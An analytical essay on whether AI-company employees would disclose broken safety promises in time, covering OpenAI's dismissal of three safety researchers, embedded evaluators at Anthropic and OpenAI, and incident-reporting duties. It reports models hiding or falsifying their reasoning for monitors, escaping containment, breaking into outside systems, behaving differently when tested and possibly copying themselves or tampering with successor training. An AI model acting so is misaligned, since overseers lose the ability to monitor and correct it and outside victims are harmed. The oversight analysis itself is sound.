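### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on alignment, the effort to make AI models act as people intend. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and later called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute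 over AI risks* (2026).

The affair began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's then-latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. This matters to safety researchers because current models write out their reasoning as they work, and reading it is one of the few ways to see what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's staff had relied on such written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but said he was worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor.

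The *Journal* later reported what followed in an article that Mint republished as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who had helped METR with its inquiry. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with him. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

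Korbak's job included talking to METR and Redwood as OpenAI's technical contact, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He said the company objected to his using unapproved channels. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to withdraw her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any.

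Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and campaigns for more pressure on the companies, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. That is plausible, but the reasons could also differ because a leak inquiry found different things about each person. A company whose unreleased designs appear in the press has an ordinary commercial motive to look for the source. OpenAI has published no evidence against the three researchers, and they say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

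The three did reveal new facts about the investigation and about a dispute inside OpenAI. Over the summer, Balesni and others had proposed that developers agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, and he had discussed the idea with a board member. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that preserving the ability to monitor models' reasoning needs an industry-wide commitment, but no such commitment existed for the company to break. The Information, citing an unknown source, had reported the news about Astra's design, which is closer to a safety matter than anything in the researchers' letter.

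Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Their reluctance matters most on the subject that led to the dismissals. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to discuss the design of its models with them, because such information was likely to leak. OpenAI tested a similar arrangement, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. So if a developer adopted a design that made its models harder to monitor, outside evaluators might not be allowed to know. The public would then have to rely on staff to disclose it, after those staff had seen three colleagues dismissed.

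### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The former employees described a reckless culture at the companies. Coxon said he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

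As the press reported it, the former employees' testimony was again a judgement on known facts. They named no broken promise, and they had all left before they spoke. The companies' witnesses added a little. Asked how likely the worst case was, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. She said the company should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could control them. An employee could now hold the company to that statement, although Dwyer may not have meant it as a formal commitment. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when councillors raised the dismissals, Dwyer said she had not been involved and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

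The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and give them part of any fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. Dyck and colleagues had found that such rewards were associated with more disclosures by healthcare employees. But there are no fines to share when the conduct is legal, and nearly everything the former employees described was legal.

### Disclosures in October and November

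Two people who left Google DeepMind revealed that their contracts banned them from criticising the company for life. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC about the ban and said she had resigned over Google's military work. The same day Andreas Kirsch, who had also quit over military contracts, posted the text of the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He had raised it in a formal internal complaint in September without result. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November Google said it had removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

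Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any contract term that would stop an employee from making a protected disclosure, but that covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes and dangers to health and safety. One employee suspected that the clause was meant to intimidate people, whether or not a court would enforce it. The company backed down within days of publicity, as OpenAI had over its exit agreements in 2024.

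On 24 November Axios published a larger set of insider accounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to use these models only within the company that built them, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

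These facts were partly new and came out before the models reached the public, which seldom happened in the older scandals. But the sources were anonymous, some worked outside the companies, and the article gives no test results, so a reader cannot tell whether a model hid its reasoning once or in a tenth of all runs. Withholding a model from the public would not remove the danger either, since unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

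The latest disclosure this year was a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary, acting through one court in Washington, could have stopped a developer from training a dangerous model, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Wiblin argued that this fitted badly with Anthropic's calls for regulation, though he understood why the company would not want to give more discretion to an administration hostile to it. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who could be anyone who received the draft.

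### How much came first from employees

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, said before the October hearing that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI", as Chen reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). For 2025 and 2026, her claim is mostly wrong about who first revealed the facts, but partly right about who drew attention to them. Insiders were first to reveal 3 of the 18 entries in the table. Companies were first with five, victims with two and outsiders with three, while the other five came from reporters or leaks with unidentified sources. If all of those sources were employees, the insiders' share would rise to 8 of 18, or 44%.

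These proportions depend on how the events are divided, and a single entry can matter more than several others. The pattern is clearer for the seven entries that describe particular incidents involving AI models. Companies announced four of them, victims two and the press one. Employees must have found many of these incidents before their companies announced them, and some of those employees helped METR to investigate. They did not need to go to a reporter, because after July the companies had strong reasons to publish incidents themselves, as Hugging Face had shown that a victim might do it first.

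Employees contributed most when the company did not want to disclose something and outsiders could not find it out. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that people inside had warned about the accident, with two staff members asking for better monitoring months before the intrusion, or that managers had put the release date first. Yet none of the three disclosures that came first from insiders identified a specific public promise about safety that a developer had broken. The one clear case of that, xAI's missed deadline, was found by people who checked the date in a published policy.

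## Would AI employees speak before harm?

Outsiders could tell that xAI had missed its deadline by checking the date, but most safety commitments concern work that only staff can see. The public's chance of hearing about a breach in time therefore depends largely on who inside the company would notice it and how long they would have before the harm.

### Five promises and the people who would see them broken

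If a developer broke a promise to test its models before release, the testers would know almost at once, and often beforehand, since somebody has to schedule the tests. A month before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI's preparedness team expected to be short of time. The harm would usually grow with use, though a model that helped somebody make a weapon could do most of its damage in one event. Theranos is the closest historical case, because its laboratory staff watched the quality checks fail and saw managers choose which results to report. Two of the staff objected within months, but at an AI developer that could be too late, since a launch can follow the tests within days.

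Security is harder to judge from inside. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A few security engineers might know for years that the protection was weaker than the company had promised. A theft could go unnoticed, and the thief might wait before using the copy. A warning would have to come before the theft, because nobody can take the weights back. Of the four scandals, Boeing is the most similar, since engineers there had questioned the single sensor almost three years before the first crash. Citicorp Center is a closer match, since one engineer understood a hidden weakness and the owners could still repair it.

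Some developers promise to add safeguards, or to pause, once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The people who run the capability tests would have the results within days, but a few senior staff decide whether the model has reached that level. This again resembles Boeing, which rated an unwanted activation of MCAS just below the level that would have required a backup sensor. Most engineers had no part in that rating. With an AI model, the harm could come in a single event.

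A broken promise of resources for safety research would attract less notice. The research team would know within a budget quarter or two, as Superalignment did when managers refused its requests for chips. But the harm would come years later, if at all, and nobody could show which failure the missing research would have prevented. Facebook is the closest case, because its managers could drop a study without any outsider noticing, and no rule set how much research the company had to do.

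The last promise is to contain models during internal deployment, meaning their use inside the company before or without release. Staff who oversee training runs could spot a breach within minutes if the monitoring works, and two OpenAI employees saw months before July 2026 that the monitoring was inadequate. The harm comes in separate events and falls on outsiders, as it did at Boeing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes possibilities worse than a break-in, such as a model setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampering with the training of its successor.

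| Promise | Who would notice first | How soon | Shape of harm | Nearest of the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers | Days, or before the breach | Grows with use, sometimes one event | Theranos |
| Security of model weights | Security engineers | Possibly years before a theft | Long after the breach | Boeing |
| Safeguards or a pause at a threshold | Testers, then senior staff | Days for the figures, longer for the decision | Possibly one event | Boeing |
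| Resources for safety research | The research team | One or two budget quarters | Delayed and hard to trace | Facebook |
| Containment during internal deployment | Staff who monitor the models | Minutes to months | Repeated events | Boeing |

Three of the five promises fit the Boeing case, where no insider is known to have told an outsider about the flight-control software before the first crash. None fits the Volkswagen case, where engineers deliberately built the breach into the product. A developer would be in Volkswagen's position if it knew that a model had crossed a threshold and told the public it had not, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

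### What a delay means at the current pace

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had estimated 4.2 months in May. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds in a fixed share of attempts, usually half. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) over a delay of *t* months.

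At Theranos, 18 months passed between Shultz's email to Holmes and the newspaper report, which is 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold. At Boeing, 35 months passed between Forkner's messages and their publication, or nearly nine doublings. Because the doubling time is uncertain, the last column below uses seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
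|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, disclosure to publication | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o tests to disclosure | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Facebook, disclosure to publication | 9 | 2.25 | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Theranos, email to publication | 18 | 4.5 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| Boeing, messages to publication | 35 | 8.75 | 430-fold | 32-fold |

Suppose an employee objects when the company's best model can do a 16-hour task. After a delay as long as the one at Theranos, the newest model could do about nine weeks of full-time work, and after one as long as Boeing's, more than three years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the Boeing figure is an extrapolation far beyond what anyone has measured.

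Task length measures capability, and a 23-fold increase in capability does not mean 23 times as much harm. A model that can do nine weeks of accounting may do it safely. The harm depends on who can use the model, what the company lets it connect to and how good the safeguards are, and some of these may improve during the delay.

If harm did grow at the same rate as task length, though, the last months of a delay would matter far more than the first. If harm were steady over 18 months, as with the gas heaters, an employee who spoke four months earlier would prevent 22% of it. If it doubled every four months, she would prevent 52%. Speaking a little sooner would therefore matter more in AI than it did at Theranos, provided that harm does grow this way.

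A delay also makes the evidence outdated. Boeing's planes were the same type in 2019 as in 2017, but AI developers replace their models often. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a disclosure that took 18 months would describe a model with about a dozen successors, and the company could reply that it had already fixed the problem.

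### Reasons to expect early disclosure

Employees of AI developers have organised on a scale that those at the four older companies did not. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the three, counting 1,386 signatories and guessing that they made up 8% to 10% of the staff at frontier developers.

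But signing a letter is much easier than revealing a breach. The letter asked the American government to act, did not accuse any company of a specific failing, and had more than a thousand signatories.

Having many people in the know does not guarantee a leak either, because their choices are not independent. Colleagues have the same managers and the same fears, and each can see that nobody else has spoken. Suppose instead that each person who knew of a breach independently had a 5% chance of telling an outsider in any given year. The chance that at least one would speak within a year would be 14% with three people and 64% with 20. On the same assumptions, if 20 Volkswagen employees had known the company's secret for nine years, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been about one in 10,000.

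The same dependence can encourage disclosure. After Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI in May 2024, reporters published several more accounts within two months. The letter of July 2026 may have a similar effect, because worried employees learned from it that hundreds of their colleagues were worried too.

One disclosure by insiders did come before the event. On 8 October the three researchers OpenAI had already dismissed published a letter urging it to keep its month-old promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they said they feared it would retreat. OpenAI replied that it was still committed. The terms it announced 39 days later fell short of the promise in several respects. The warning was largely right, but it did not change the outcome.

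AI developers also keep many written records. A reporter who has the emails can confirm a story much faster than one who has only people's memories. Documents supported the reports on OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 and on its staff's warnings about monitoring in 2026. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept its agents' messages.

Someone still has to take the records out of the company. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to outside organisations, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If staff start sharing their doubts only aloud or in disappearing messages, there will be fewer documents to find.

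The other advantage is press interest. Shultz had no reporter to call in March 2014, whereas an AI employee can choose among dozens. In the four scandals, outside pressure did more than anything else to bring the slowest insiders forward, and the AI companies face that pressure before any catastrophe. However, most of it came after the July attack, and the two OpenAI employees had warned about monitoring before then.

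### Reasons to expect late disclosure

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model as they could test a rented Volkswagen. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Leaving out unreleased models can also make AI progress look slower. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up. Including unreleased models, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

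Containment is a partial exception, because models that escape leave traces on other people's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. For the other promises, outsiders get no such evidence until much later.

The wording of the promises is a more serious obstacle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about models that existed on 15 July, using a private version of the company's report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy looked to have been crossed already. Anthropic said it would publish its own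 analysis of where it stood against the policy.

People with months of access and a professional interest in the question could say only "plausible". An ordinary employee who suspected the same thing would have no clear breach to report, and her manager could disagree in good faith. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, could compare their cars with a limit in grams per mile. The review also came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed, almost long enough for task length to double, and Anthropic had finished training newer models in the meantime.

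Fear of dismissal has become more concrete since October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which Tomek Korbak, the third dismissed researcher, said he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He believed OpenAI had dismissed him for these warnings. OpenAI released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers say they got no written reasons, so even if the memo is true, their colleagues cannot tell which conduct to avoid, and the cautious choice is to avoid outside organisations altogether.

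Yet people kept talking, as the anonymous accounts Axios published in November show. A company can easily survive such warnings, though, if they come without test results. California's protection for AI employees who report catastrophic risks may not cover someone who reveals only a broken promise.

Finally, the harm might happen all at once. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so only a warning beforehand could have prevented it.

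However, the early incidents have been numerous and mostly minor. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and only some involved other people's systems. Each gave someone inside the company a reason to speak before anything worse happened. But a run of harmless incidents can also persuade staff that the danger is small. If each incident had a 0.1% chance of turning into a disaster, 80 would carry a combined risk of about 8%, and the most likely outcome by far would still be no disaster.

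### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An employee who could raise a concern with an independent evaluator working inside the company would not have to find a reporter or a lawyer first. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Until then, METR, Apollo Research and a few similar groups had mostly tested models from outside, on terms that varied by project.

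The older terms could be restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It neither vetoed the review nor redacted any of it, but readers had to take the underlying facts on trust.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally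 privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can, however, demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted material.

This is the most promising of the new arrangements for shortening the time to disclosure. A worried employee would be doing nothing unusual by talking to METR, so she would need much less courage than Shultz did. METR's staff could also check her claim against internal systems within days. The exception for model architecture is a gap, as the dispute over Astra's design showed.

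Redactions could also matter more than the narrow categories suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, came from an 11-week study of the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He also said that the study had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it. As far as is known, the embedded team had not published findings under its own, freer terms by early December.

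METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An employee would be sensible to prefer it to Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which is less independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies with significant commercial ties to a developer should not do this job.

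### OpenAI's narrower programme

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The four organisations will have access to some internal models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so the programme may well satisfy it.

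Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and can report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

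Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, during training and in internal use, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

The rules on talking to staff matter most for disclosure. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none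 of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

An OpenAI employee who wanted to report a broken promise quietly would do better to avoid the embedded evaluators, because approaching them would alert the company. Korbak's dismissal would be another reason for caution.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are fair points about a pilot, but Altman did not describe a pilot when he made his promise in September.

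Even with full access, the four assessors would not cover every promise. OpenAI says their first assessments concern how its models behave and how well its safeguards work during training and internal use. Those assessments bear on its promises about containment and, in part, testing. As OpenAI describes the programme, nobody will check whether safety researchers get the computing power the company promised or whether its model weights are safe from theft. The public would still depend on insiders to learn of a broken promise in either area.

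### Duties to report, and regulators who can check

A duty to report incidents would mean that individual employees no longer had to decide whether to speak up. An employee who found that an agent had broken into a government website would fill in a form, and the company would have to pass it on by a deadline. When reporting was voluntary, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. The deadline would need to run from the event, or the rules would need to require companies to search their logs, because a company can't report what it has not noticed, as with the attack on Hugging Face.

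Duties to report incidents suit containment failures and the theft of model weights, which are distinct events that can be dated. They do little to expose breaches of a developer's other promises. A shortened test or a refused request for chips isn't an incident in the usual sense, and a company could sincerely believe that a model was just below a threshold and so had nothing to report.

Regulators can also demand information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's announcement. His complaint made public a count of more than 80 losses of control, whereas OpenAI itself had described only a small number of cases. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta called the company's safety promises deceptive,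 and that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported a further allegation that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. An employee with evidence of those signs could now contact an official who already has an open investigation and can demand the logs.

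Volkswagen's regulators acted quickly on a confession partly because they could test the cars themselves. A regulator who receives a claim about an unreleased AI model would need access to the model and the skill to examine it.

The tests themselves are still weak. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who said it is very difficult to be sure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as systems grow more complex. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research reported from joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Volkswagen's cars did the same by design, and road tests eventually caught them. For AI, a regulator's best equivalent to a road test would be the records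 of what a model did during real work inside the company, which it could subpoena.

Bonta has asked the court for an injunction. If a judge ordered OpenAI to contain its models in a particular way, an employee who saw the company fail to do so could report a breach of a court order, as Meta's staff could under Meta's proposed settlement with the states. No court has ruled on the case yet, and nobody in the United States can keep an AI model off the market the way the EPA could block the sale of a car.
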